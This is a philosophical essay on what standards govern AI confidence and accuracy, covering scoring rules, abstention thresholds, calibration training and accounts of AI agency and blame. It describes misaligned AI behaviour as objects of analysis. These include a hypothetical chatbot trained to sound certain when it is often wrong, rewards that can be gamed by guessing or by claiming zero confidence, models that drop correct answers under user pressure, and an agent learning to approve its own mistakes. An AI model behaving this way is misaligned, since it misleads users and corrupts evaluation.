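The more serious worry is that makers could set a bad standard. If a company wanted its chatbot to overstate its confidence, overconfident answers would meet the company's standard, and users could not call them defective by that standard. Whether users have any grounds for calling them defective depends on whether the standard comes from what the makers intended, what training selected for, or the content of the output itself.

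### A clock set five minutes fast

Ann is often late, so she sets her kitchen clock five minutes fast. At 8:00 it reads 8:05, which is false but helps her leave on time. If the battery weakens and the clock loses five minutes, its reading becomes accurate and Ann misses her bus. A clock's accuracy is therefore not the same as how well it serves its owner's purpose.

Selection doesn't clearly settle whether Ann's clock is working well. Factories make clocks of this type because earlier ones kept good time and people bought them. That history suggests that the clock's function is to show the right time, and it is showing the wrong time. But Ann leaves the clock at this setting because it gets her out of the house, and by that history it is working well. Both are histories of something being kept because it worked, so we can't use the idea of selection to decide which one counts.

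Ann's clock is inaccurate, even though she could learn to read "8:05" as eight o'clock, much as a user who knew a system's habits could read its "90%" as 60%. If she always subtracted the five minutes, setting the clock fast wouldn't help her. It helps only on mornings when she forgets to subtract and believes it is 8:05. Her purpose therefore depends on the reading having its ordinary meaning, which makes the reading false.

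### A model trained to sound certain

System D is a hypothetical chatbot that is right 60% of the time and says "definitely" in nearly every answer. Its developers trained it on users' ratings, and users liked answers that sounded sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists rewards that favour confident answers, correct or not, among the causes of overconfidence in language models.

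The developers may have wanted this result, because customers stay with confident chatbots. Or they may have wanted an honest chatbot and not noticed that the ratings rewarded confidence.

| | By the makers' intentions | By what selection favoured | By the content of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's clock | Succeeds | Fails by the history of the design, succeeds by the history of the setting | Fails |
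| System D, if its developers wanted certainty | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| System D, if its developers wanted honesty | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

System D gives the same answers in both versions and misleads the same people to the same extent, so it would be strange if its "definitely" were defective in only one version. The developers' intentions matter a great deal to how we should judge the developers, but they don't seem to change the quality of the answers.

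Intentions are also a poor source of standards because they can be missing or in conflict. The engineers may have wanted calibration while the managers wanted subscriptions, and probably nobody had any view on how sure System D should be about the winner of a particular award. Some makers also intend to deceive. If a butcher adjusts his scale to read 100 grams heavy, it works as he planned, but an inspector can show that it is inaccurate without knowing his plans.

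An appeal to selection does no better with System D. Training favoured "definitely" because it got high ratings, so on a purely historical account of function the word performs its function, as the rabbit's false alarms did. A defender of that account could object that the ratings were supposed to track the quality of the answers, but that is what the developers hoped the ratings would do, and they actually selected for sounding sure.

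The standard most plausibly comes from the content of System D's answers. "Definitely" and "90%" are ordinary English, and the developers didn't decide what they mean. But the standard also depends on how the output is used. A false "It's definitely typhus" is a defect in an answer that people act on, but not in a doctor's line in a play that someone asked System D to write. Developers can influence how the output is used by selling the program as a source of information or as a toy, so they have some say in whether the standard of accuracy applies, but not in what it requires.

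The company might try to escape the standard by announcing that System D's answers are for entertainment only. If people believed the announcement and used the program only for fun, "definitely" would be no worse than a line in a play. If they kept asking it about their medicines and acting on its answers, the announcement might limit what they could demand from the company, but four in ten answers would still be false and would still lead people to make mistakes.

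On this view the standard still depends on people, because it comes from how they use the output. But it applies whether or not anyone is responsible when the output falls short, and the makers can't meet it just by wanting something else.

### What next-token training and right-or-wrong grading reward

Developers don't choose a model's answers one by one. They choose what to reward, and different rewards favour quite different uses of confidence.

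Next-token training penalises a model with the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. If 70% of the texts that contain a certain question continue with "yes" and 30% with "no", the model's expected penalty is lowest when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. But 0.7 is only the frequency of "yes" in the texts, and most of the people who wrote "yes" may have been wrong. A scoring rule can therefore be proper even if the probability it rewards a model for matching isn't the one we care about.

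After this stage, developers usually train and compare models on questions with known answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* observes that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular tests it examines are graded this way. In one example, a researcher asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A date picked at random has about one chance in 365 of being right, so on such a test it still scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

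This grading can reverse the ranking that users would want. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answers slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini, so it ranks lower. But it also makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, whereas o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

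Right-or-wrong grading also distorts a model's probabilities when it is used as a training reward. Suppose a model answers many similar questions with two options, and the first option is right 60% of the time. If the model picks the first option 60% of the time, it earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question. If it always picks the first option, it averages 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model's probability for the first option towards 1, although that option is still right only 60% of the time. For this reason, *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained with this reward will be overconfident.

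### When an answer is worth giving

The remedy in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is to make errors cost something and to state the cost in the question. The evaluator chooses a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the probability that an answer is right is p, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

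Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. So the expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, and otherwise the model does at least as well by saying "I don't know". According to *Abstention as an Action* (2026), this threshold goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model's answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline to answer. With no penalty for errors, the expected score would be 0.6 points.

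The penalty changes which system scores higher. System A answers all 100 questions, gets 60 right and scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60. System C can tell which of its answers are doubtful, so it answers only the 50 questions on which its confidence is 0.9. It gets 45 right and 5 wrong and scores 45 − 5 × 3 = 30. Under right-or-wrong grading, System A would have scored higher, with 60 points to System C's 45.

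Kalai and colleagues tried this on four 2025 models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with 4,326 factual questions. They expressed the rule as partial credit for declining, which creates the same incentive. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds equivalent to penalties of three and nine points, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. The scores don't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or estimated them well but failed to apply the rule.

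They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the method cut both errors and right answers, so a developer who wanted a high score would have rejected it. With the scoring rule stated in the question, the method improved every model's score at every threshold.

The threshold t is a part of the standard that does come from people's purposes. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the number of people an elevator can carry, so a sensible t is higher for elevators. The chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on the stakes. If a hospital sets t at 0.5 for questions about drug doses, and the system gives an answer with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.6, the mistake is in the hospital's choice of threshold, not in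 the system's confidence.

### Training with a scoring rule

Developers can also put a proper scoring rule into the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had models reason about a question and then give an answer and a confidence. The reward was 1 or 0 for the answer, minus the Brier penalty for the confidence. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability p that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

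The choice of rule matters because, if the reward used the logarithmic penalty instead, the model could gain by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence in it. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right would earn about 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, even with perfect calibration, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty prevents this because it can't exceed 1. The danger may be mostly theoretical. Damani and colleagues also tried rewards that left room for gaming the confidence figure, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that they showed no concrete evidence of such gaming on practical questions when they trained for correctness and calibration together.

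*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a connection between this reward and the abstention threshold to design its training. The threshold rule can be rescaled so that, at threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and declining earns nothing. A model with confidence c should then answer at every threshold below c. Its average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is c − c²/2 if its answer is right and −c²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these amounts gives 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is the reward for correctness minus the Brier penalty.

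So the Brier penalty measures, in effect, how well a confidence figure would serve people with every possible attitude to risk. This weakens the idea that the standard for a figure must come from somebody's particular purpose. System D's exaggerations suit a company that wants subscribers, but they are bad for nearly everyone who has to decide whether to act on an answer, whatever their threshold. Papineau's point that beliefs have to serve many different desires applies to confidence figures too.

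*SanSi* (2026) reports results for a reward of this type. The program chooses one of the given options. Its reward is 1 if the choice is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that choice. With a probability of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. If an option is right 60% of the time, the average reward for choosing it is positive when its probability is below 0.6 and negative when it is above. On average, this training moves the probabilities in the direction that lowers the Brier penalty.

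In three training runs, the program's expected calibration error was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, an average of about 0.076. When the same program was trained directly on the correct answers, the error was 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079, an average of about 0.093. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 71.7% and 72.0%. The improvement in calibration is small, and the comparison didn't include training with right-or-wrong rewards, so it doesn't measure how much harm those rewards do. The result is consistent with the larger improvement that Igoe and colleagues found when they trained a model on biological hypotheses with a Brier reward.

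Training with a sensible reward can still produce a model that behaves badly. *Abstention as an Action* analyses what happens when developers use error penalties to train a model that answers almost everything. At first, answering loses points overall, so the model learns to decline more often on all questions. If this happens before it has learned which questions to answer, it can get stuck declining nearly all of them, because it rarely produces the answers that would be rewarded. The reward favours answering whenever p exceeds t, but a model stuck this way hardly ever answers. "What training selected for" could mean either the behaviour the reward favours or the behaviour training produced, which is another reason not to base the standard on selection alone.

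### Judging the outputs and the makers separately

These results suggest judging outputs and conduct separately. We judge outputs by whether the answers are true and whether the confidence figures are calibrated and fit the evidence available to the system. These standards apply even if nobody is responsible for the result. We judge the conduct of the people who built and deployed the system by whether they tested it properly, rewarded the right things, chose suitable thresholds and told users what they needed to know. These are norms that apply to agents, and people can deserve blame for violating them.

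The verdict on a system's output can differ from the verdict on the people responsible for it. Suppose a system looks up a date in a respected encyclopedia and repeats a misprint with 95% confidence. The answer is false, but everyone involved may have taken every reasonable care. Conversely, a company that releases a medical program without testing it has been reckless, even if the program's figures happen to be perfectly calibrated.

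We still need to judge System D at the level of its outputs even if, as a critic might say, a complaint about the system is really a complaint about its developers. In the version where the developers wanted it to sound certain, we blame them because they sold answers that were much less reliable than they sounded, knowing that people would trust them. Our reason for blaming them therefore includes a defect in the answers. If an output were defective only when it departed from its makers' intentions, the product would have had no defect, and it would be hard to say what the developers had done wrong in making it.

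The judgment of the outputs also holds when there is nobody left to blame. If System D's company went bankrupt and a library kept the program running, the librarians would need to know that the program's "definitely" is weak evidence that an answer is correct, and they could find this out without deciding who was at fault.

The levels depend on each other in one respect, because someone has to choose which questions to measure calibration on. A hospital that needs System B's record on medicine alone but relies on its overall record is responsible for that mistake. System B's figures on the medical questions are badly calibrated whichever record the hospital looks at.

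### The testimony gap

The two-level view assumes that an output can be good or bad as a source of information without a person standing behind it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that a machine's "assertions" can justify anyone's beliefs unless one or more people accept responsibility for them. Their argument relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, and runs roughly as follows:

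1. To assert something is to act. The speaker takes on a commitment to defend the claim with reasons and to behave accordingly.
2. Only something that others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
4. So machines don't assert anything, and their outputs don't by themselves give anyone a reason to believe or do something.

Brandom illustrates the first step with a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire. She doesn't understand what she has said, since she isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run. For the third step, Sparrow and Flenady argue that responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse and be punished, and that we could never tell whether a machine felt anything. They add that their conclusion follows from any theory on which machines aren't responsible. A "testimony gap" opens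 when a machine produces a claim and nobody can answer for it, just as a "responsibility gap" opens when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

Sparrow and Flenady say that a machine's outputs are worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for the machine. This seems too strong, because they compare AI outputs to another of Brandom's examples, a parrot that reliably squawks "That's red!" at red things. The parrot isn't making a judgement, but Brandom allows, and they concede, that we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because squawks and red things reliably go together. The squawk therefore isn't worthless as evidence.

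Suppose a hiker spends a season in a remote hut with an automatic weather station that nobody maintains and whose manufacturer no longer exists. She keeps a record and finds that it rains on about 70% of the days for which the station gives a 70% chance of rain. The next time it shows 70%, she has a good reason to take a raincoat, although nobody has vouched for the station. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that she herself takes responsibility for relying on it. She does, but she would be just as responsible for a belief based on dark clouds, which are evidence of rain without anyone vouching for them.

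Their account of vouching also presupposes the standard that the two-level view puts first. They say that a person who vouches for a machine will usually need some way to check that it works properly, by which they mean that its outputs match the facts. A good record, observed over time by someone of sound judgement, may be enough even if nobody can fully explain how the machine works. Vouching is then justified partly by the machine's accuracy, so vouching can't be what makes accuracy matter.

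Sparrow and Flenady are more convincing about what the hiker can't do. She can infer rain from the station's figure, but she can't ask the station for its reasons or hold it to what follows from its forecast. Most users of AI systems are worse off, since they haven't tracked the system's accuracy themselves and ask questions unlike any in the published tests. A patient who asks about a rare combination of drugs has to trust that the system's record on ordinary medical questions also applies to hers. If a doctor makes that judgement for her, the doctor can't answer a colleague's challenge with "the machine said so", which at best shifts the blame. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against assigning responsibility to someone who had no way to check the output. There may then be nobody who can fairly answer for a claim, even though the claim is still true or false.

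They also think that AI outputs have no conceptual content. Evaluators could still score the outputs by reading them as ordinary English, just as they could if Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument were correct.

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, proposes "technology-based beliefs" as a third category alongside knowledge from instruments and testimony. It covers beliefs that people acquire from the content of a machine's sentences without treating the machine as a person. Theories of knowledge from instruments suit a fuel gauge, where we ask whether the needle reliably follows the level of fuel, but they mostly leave out what a sentence says. Theories of testimony cover what a sentence says but assume a human speaker. The new category fits the two-level view well because it lets us examine a sentence for truth without first finding someone who asserted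 it.

### A written constitution for AI reasoning

Even if makers' intentions don't settle how a system should express confidence, someone could write the standards down and ask every maker to adopt them. The philosopher Michele Loi proposes this in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*. His constitution's eight principles cover transparency, calibration, the sources of claims, the fair presentation of disagreements, responses to challenges, revision, resistance to manipulative framing, and the extra credibility speakers can earn by arguing against their own interests.

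Loi takes his test for such principles from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A policy for forming beliefs is acceptable if nobody who shares the aim of a cooperative, self-correcting environment for inquiry could reasonably reject it. People a system would mislead could reject a policy of overstating confidence, and people who need usable guidance could reject a policy of constant hedging. System D therefore fails the test in both versions. What its developers wanted doesn't change this, because the standard gets its authority from the people who rely on the system.

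This is a good explanation of why developers ought to care about calibration, but not of what calibration is. Even if every user accepted System D's manner, the answers it marked "definitely" would still be wrong four times in ten. Loi contrasts his "Liberal" constitution with a "Platonic" one, which would set a single correct way of reasoning from a privileged standpoint. Calibration doesn't quite fit that contrast, because people can debate whether to require it and on which questions to measure it, but not whether the figures match the results.

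Each principle is written as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". On the two-level view, the principles describe both how a system's outputs ought to be and what developers ought to bring about. Loi leaves open whether developers should do this through training, written instructions to the model or other means.

Some of the principles go well beyond accuracy. Loi ran a preregistered study in which AI systems rated the strength of short political arguments attributed to different organisations. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average rating of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when the same text was attributed to the College Republicans. It rated an argument about civil rights almost the same under both attributions, at 0.742 and 0.721. A simple preference for one organisation can't explain this, because it would have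 shifted the ratings of both arguments alike.

No answer key gives the true strength of these arguments, so an accuracy score can't show which ratings are wrong. Loi accepts that a system can take sources into account, since people learn something when a speaker argues against her own side and has something real to lose by it. But he objects to merging different questions into a single rating. Doubt about whether CODEPINK really made an argument is a reason to doubt the attribution, not a flaw in the argument. Loi's standard is about how a rating fits the reasons for it, which is close to Burge's requirement that a belief be as strong as its support. The two-level view can include this standard among its tests of outputs, as long as it doesn't reduce all those tests to accuracy and calibration.

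The principles about challenge and revision are harder to fit in. They require a system to answer objections with reasons, and to change its policies when reasons call for it but not under mere pressure. Evaluators can test for this from the outside, just as they can test whether a model revises its answers because of evidence. But a system that passed these tests across a wide range of subjects would be responding to epistemic reasons, and Lackey, Hieronymi and McHugh favour an account on which that capacity is what makes something an epistemic agent.

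## When an AI system might be subject to agential norms

Gathering evidence, answering objections and revising conclusions are things a system does. Accuracy and calibration concern its final answers, so they may miss faults in how it reached them.

### A calibrated agent that never runs the test

System E, a hypothetical AI agent, reviews software and reports how likely each function is to contain a bug. Half of the functions contain one. System E could run a quick test that is right 95% of the time, but it never does and instead reports 50% for every function.

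System E is perfectly calibrated, and 50% is the right figure on the evidence it has. Its Brier penalty is 0.25 per report. If it ran the test and then reported 95% or 5%, its average penalty would be 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, which shows that better reports were possible. But a system with no means of testing would also score 0.25, even though it had done all it could. System E is open to criticism because it could have run the test and didn't. This criticism appeals to a norm of inquiry, which concerns what questions to look into and how much evidence to gather before answering.

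Norms of inquiry look more like instructions to agents than norms of belief do, since people can't believe at will but can decide to check. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, even describe agency as a form of inquiry. An agent acts on expectations, and the outcome can show that they were wrong, so every action is also an experiment. But Chai and Railton allow that agency can be very slight, as in a robotic vacuum cleaner that starts up from time to time to check how dusty the floor is. We can say that the vacuum cleaner ought to check more often without holding it responsible for anything.

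A defender of non-agential norms can therefore reply that we should score policies as well as answers, where a policy is a rule for when to run the test and what to report. Suppose that running the test adds a penalty of 0.05 on the same scale as the Brier penalty. The average total penalty is then 0.0475 + 0.05 = 0.0975 for testing every function and 0.25 for never testing. Testing is the better policy whenever the penalty for running the test is less than 0.2025. System E's policy is defective, even if nobody is responsible for it, because another policy available to the system does better.

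To score a policy, someone has to decide how much to penalize running a test, which depends on how much the users mind waiting, and how much each question matters. If System E could choose which functions to review, it could earn an excellent score by reviewing only trivial ones. These decisions are like choosing the questions for a calibration test, and they don't turn the score into a judgment of anyone's conduct.

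Policy scores miss one difference. Suppose nothing inside one version of System E connects the test with the question about bugs, while another version represents the test as an easy way to settle the question and reports 50% anyway. Both have the same policy and score, but the second looks more like a person who knows how to check and doesn't bother. We would call that person negligent. Whether an AI system could be negligent depends on what it takes to be an agent to whom a norm can be addressed.

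### Coherent beliefs that change with the evidence

On one proposal, an epistemic agent needs coherent degrees of belief that it revises rationally. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson tested whether language models could meet this condition. They trained small models, which they call rankers, on texts in an artificial language that can express only which of two objects comes first in an order. The language has names for 200 objects and a simple logic in which, for example, if a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c.

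The rankers' degrees of belief were inconsistent at first, even though each text they learned from was consistent. Earlier work suggests that this could be a kind of voting paradox. Suppose three texts give the orders a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two of the three put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a. A model that accepted the majority order for each pair would accept all three claims, which can't be true together.

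Betz and Richardson then had the rankers generate texts expressing their own provisional beliefs and trained them further on those texts. The rankers' degrees of belief gradually became more coherent. When the researchers introduced new evidence, rankers that continued this self-training adjusted their other beliefs roughly as Bayesian principles require. Rankers that did not continue it failed to keep their beliefs coherent overall. Betz and Richardson conclude that rankers can count as epistemic agents.

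Current chatbots meet this condition only partly, if at all, since their confidence figures are often incoherent and their weights, unlike the rankers', normally stay fixed while people use them. The condition also seems too weak to make agential norms apply. A spam filter that applies Bayes' theorem can have coherent probabilities and revise them exactly as the evidence requires, but nobody thinks it can be negligent. Betz and Richardson do exclude systems whose rationality comes from built-in rules, but they do so because such systems can't show whether rational skills emerge from learning a language, which has no bearing on whether the systems are agents. System E could satisfy the condition too, since its figures may be coherent and it may revise them perfectly whenever somebody else runs the test and shows it the result.

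### Commitments that survive changing conditions

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes the more demanding condition that people can hold a system accountable to a norm only if it is committed to that norm. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, he distinguishes a commitment from a disposition. Someone may be disposed to scroll through social media all evening without thinking they ought to. A person with a commitment is ready to accept criticism for falling short of it and to try to do better.

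To make commitments testable, Fleig-Goldstein starts from the best strategy for reaching a goal, given the environment and the system's limitations. A system has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity toward a goal if it still uses the best available strategy after someone changes those limitations. He argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a commitment to the goal. The commitment is stronger if it survives more kinds of interference. For example, a vegan who would eat meat only when starving is more committed than one who would eat it when a restaurant serves nothing else.

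An experimenter could apply this test to System E by making its tests ten times slower, or by adding a false note that a function is known to be safe. An agent committed to finding bugs would save the slow tests for the most doubtful functions and check the note before relying on it. System E would keep reporting 50%, so it has no such commitment.

Fleig-Goldstein thinks that some language models have commitments, though limited ones. GPT-3 often switched to the wrong answer when a user insisted that 3 + 3 = 7, but GPT-4 kept giving the right one. By contrast, some image generators drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised when users pointed this out, and drew another elephant. He thinks this inability to correct an error counts against a system much more than the error itself.

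Commitment alone doesn't settle whether a failure is blameworthy. In one of Fleig-Goldstein's examples, a driver misses a change in the speed limit. If another car was overtaking dangerously at that moment, the lapse is excusable. If she was preoccupied with work, she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. If she was drunk, and is caught drunk twice more, she should lose it. He suggests the main difference is whether the agent could reasonably overcome the limitation that caused the failure. If an agent can't improve enough, he thinks we should stop treating it as competent, and then blame no longer applies. On this view, if System E kept reporting 50% after repeated correction, its users should withdraw it from service and blame someone other than the system.

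The account makes commitments too easy to have. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a smart toaster could be weakly committed to toasting bread, and that one might say something similar of a stream that finds its way downhill around every obstacle. He replies that such commitments are weak and have very limited goals. But a stream can't accept criticism, and readiness to accept criticism was part of what distinguished a commitment from a disposition. So adapting to obstacles doesn't seem to be enough for commitment, although a system that abandoned a norm at the first obstacle would be a poor candidate for accountability.

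### Choice, control and reasons

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will, none of which mentions norms. The system must act on states like beliefs and desires, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and those states must make the difference to what it does. He thinks a system meets these conditions if we have good explanatory reasons to describe it as meeting them.

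Deterministic algorithms don't rule this out, in his view, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Even if the exact state of every chip fixes what a system does next, a description of its goals and information may leave several actions open, and we explain choices at that level. As for control, an intention makes the difference to an action if, in similar circumstances, the action would occur with the intention and would not occur without it. The experiments that altered a model's internal activity, and so changed how often it declined to answer, provide some evidence of roughly this kind.

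System E is a poor candidate by List's standard. He denies free will to thermostats and chess computers because we can explain them at least as simply without mentioning choices, and "it always outputs 50%" is a very simple explanation of System E's reports. A failure to test is harder to call a choice when it is more mechanical. If System E instead tested most functions, skipped those it expected nobody to check, and changed its behaviour when its expectations changed, we would have some reason to explain its reports by its goals.

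List adds that free will isn't enough for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral cognition. Great apes probably have free will but largely lack this capacity. By analogy, responsibility for an epistemic failing seems to require some grasp of evidence, such as being able to recognise that a test bears on a question. This is close to the reasons-responsiveness that Lackey, Hieronymi and McHugh require of epistemic agents.

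Current models respond to reasons, but also to pressure. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Eno Agolli cites research in which a model resisted contrary advice when its confidence in its answer was above a certain level, and gave way easily when it was below. Other studies he cites found that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them without giving a reason. To test whether System E responds to reasons, an experimenter could vary how informative a check is and how many resources it uses, and separately vary how insistently a user asks for a quick answer. If System E ran informative checks more often than useless ones that used the same resources, it would be responding to an epistemic reason.

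Simion's account requires only an unobstructed capacity to respond, so an agent that never uses the capacity can still be at fault. Suppose System E runs the right tests as soon as a user tells it to check its work. That suggests it had the capacity all along, just as a student's success after a reminder suggests she could have done the work without one. But if the prompt also explains when to test and how to interpret the results, much of the capacity may come from the prompt. And if System E's operators had instructed it to answer immediately, that instruction might count as an obstruction.

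*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* gives the least demanding account. It defines an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues epistemic goals without sustained human input and actively shapes what others can know. The paper distinguishes this from a narrower kind of epistemic agency, the capacity to examine one's own beliefs, and leaves open whether AI systems have it. A version of System E that worked unsupervised and published its findings would meet the broad definition. Systems that meet it can mislead many people at once, so the definition helps identify which systems need close evaluation, but meeting it doesn't imply that a system is answerable for what it reports.

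### An agent that keeps a conclusion it judges unjustified

In Agolli's central case, an agent traces how a function in a software library handles input from untrusted users and soundly concludes that an attacker could exploit the function. A reliable evaluator then warns it, misleadingly, that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. Agolli calls the agent epistemically akratic because it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify the belief.

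An obvious remedy is a veto, a rule that removes any conclusion the agent rejects when it assesses its own reasoning. The best argument for a veto is that an agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones does better by deferring to all of them. Suppose an agent receives warnings about 1,000 conclusions, 900 based on defective reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. It gains one point for each sound conclusion it keeps, loses one for each defective conclusion it keeps, and gets nothing for those it drops. The agent scores −800 if it keeps everything and 0 if it drops everything.

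Agolli then supposes that the process for deciding which conclusions to keep uses an internal signal of sound reasoning. The self-assessment has no access to this signal but uses separate evidence, such as a fallible check of the disputed step. The agent keeps a conclusion when the signal is present, and judges it justified when the check is favourable.

| Signal | Check | Sound | Defective | Does the agent keep the conclusion? | Does it judge the conclusion justified? |
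|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Yes | No |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | No | Yes |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | No | No |

The agent keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 defective ones, for a score of 50. With a veto, it would keep only the conclusions in the top row and score 37. The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but it does badly on the 101 that the veto would remove, 57 of which are sound. This is because the veto acts only on conclusions the agent would otherwise keep. In those cases the signal is present, and the signal usually indicates sound reasoning.

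The result depends on how good the signal is. The signal is present for 5% of the defective conclusions that the self-assessment rejects. If it were present for 10%, the agent would keep 88 of those conclusions along with the 57 sound ones, and the veto would improve its score. Agolli also acknowledges that nobody has shown that any current system has this structure. In one study he cites, a probe separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model's own verdicts did, scoring 0.85 against the verdicts' 0.74. But that study measured whether answers were correct, and correct answers can come from bad reasoning.

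Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree carries a similar risk. Agolli describes an auditing agent that concludes from a shared identifier that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent keeps this conclusion even though its self-assessment correctly rejects it. Unlike the first agent, this one should give up its conclusion. A reward for agreement doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so the auditing agent could earn it by learning to approve its own mistake.

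Agolli would keep the self-assessment but use it to direct further inquiry. Suppose reporting a sound conclusion earns a point, reporting a defective one loses a point, and each check, which reliably detects defects, subtracts 0.2 points. If the agent reports all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked, it earns 57 − 44 = 13 points. If it checks them first, it earns 57 − 0.2 × 101 = 36.8. Checking the 39 conclusions approved in the self-assessment would lower their total from 37 to 30.2. The agent therefore does best if it keeps the disputed conclusions for its own use and checks them before reporting them. This is policy scoring again, and the argument for it holds whether or not the agent is responsible for anything.

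It is less clear that "akratic" describes one agent at odds with itself. A model might respond to one prompt with the claim that a function is exploitable and to another with the claim that its analysis doesn't justify that conclusion. Agolli agrees that this would not be akrasia. For akrasia, he requires that the agent use the conclusion as a premise in further reasoning and act on it, and that its negative judgment of the analysis govern how it qualifies its reports and whether it asks for verification. He also proposes an experiment in which changing the internal signal should affect whether the agent keeps its conclusion but not its self-assessment. When the signal is strong, changing the evaluator's record should affect the self-assessment but not whether the agent keeps its conclusion.

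That experiment could show that there are two states with separate grounds, but two components of a machine can also have separate grounds. A building's smoke detector and heat detector would pass a similar test, and nobody would call the building akratic when only one of them went off. The functional roles of the two states do more to connect them. If the negative judgment leads the system to check the conclusion, and the result can change either state, then the system itself can at least resolve the conflict.

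Even then, "akratic" needn't be a criticism. In the case in the table, the akratic agent is following the best policy open to it, so its akrasia is no reason to think it has done badly. The auditing agent has done badly because its conclusion has no support, and we can say that without calling it akratic. To criticise it further for ignoring its own judgment, we would need to show that it could have treated that judgment as a reason to give up the conclusion. Agolli's argument about design doesn't depend on this, since he says it applies equally if the conflicting states are only the outputs of two processes. For his purposes, "akratic" can simply describe a conflict between components.

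### Blaming the system and blaming its makers

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that AI systems can deserve blame for what they do, in what they call the attributability sense. If Abegail steps on your foot because someone pushed her, and Babila steps on it because she wants to hurt you, it's fitting to think Babila cruel and to disapprove of what she did, because only her action expresses something about the person who did it. Blame in this sense needn't involve resentment, and it doesn't imply that anyone deserves punishment.

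Altehenger and colleagues use the example of Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, to show how conduct expresses a lack of good will. Travis finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night and runs him over because stopping would delay him and nobody will know. They argue that the conduct of some AI systems can likewise express indifference to moral considerations. They rely on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's account, which explains good and ill will in terms of desires, so a system would need states that play the role of desires. A system with such states can be blameworthy in this sense even if it feels nothing.

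In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) separately ask whether there is any point in blaming such systems. They claim only that we have some reason to do so, which other reasons may outweigh. By blaming a system, we can protest against what happened, show which norms we uphold and start a conversation about them, even if only other people are listening. Altehenger and Menges don't appeal to retribution, partly because they doubt that blame can harm something that has no painful experiences.

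The main worry is that blaming AI systems would shield their makers. A company whose self-driving taxi runs someone over would benefit if people blamed the taxi for being ruthless. But in principle, blaming one party doesn't excuse another. If Travis's employer had rewarded speed and ignored complaints, we would blame both Travis and his employer. Since a developer has far more control over an AI system's goals than an employer has over a driver's, evidence that a taxi is indifferent to human life is usually also evidence against its developer.

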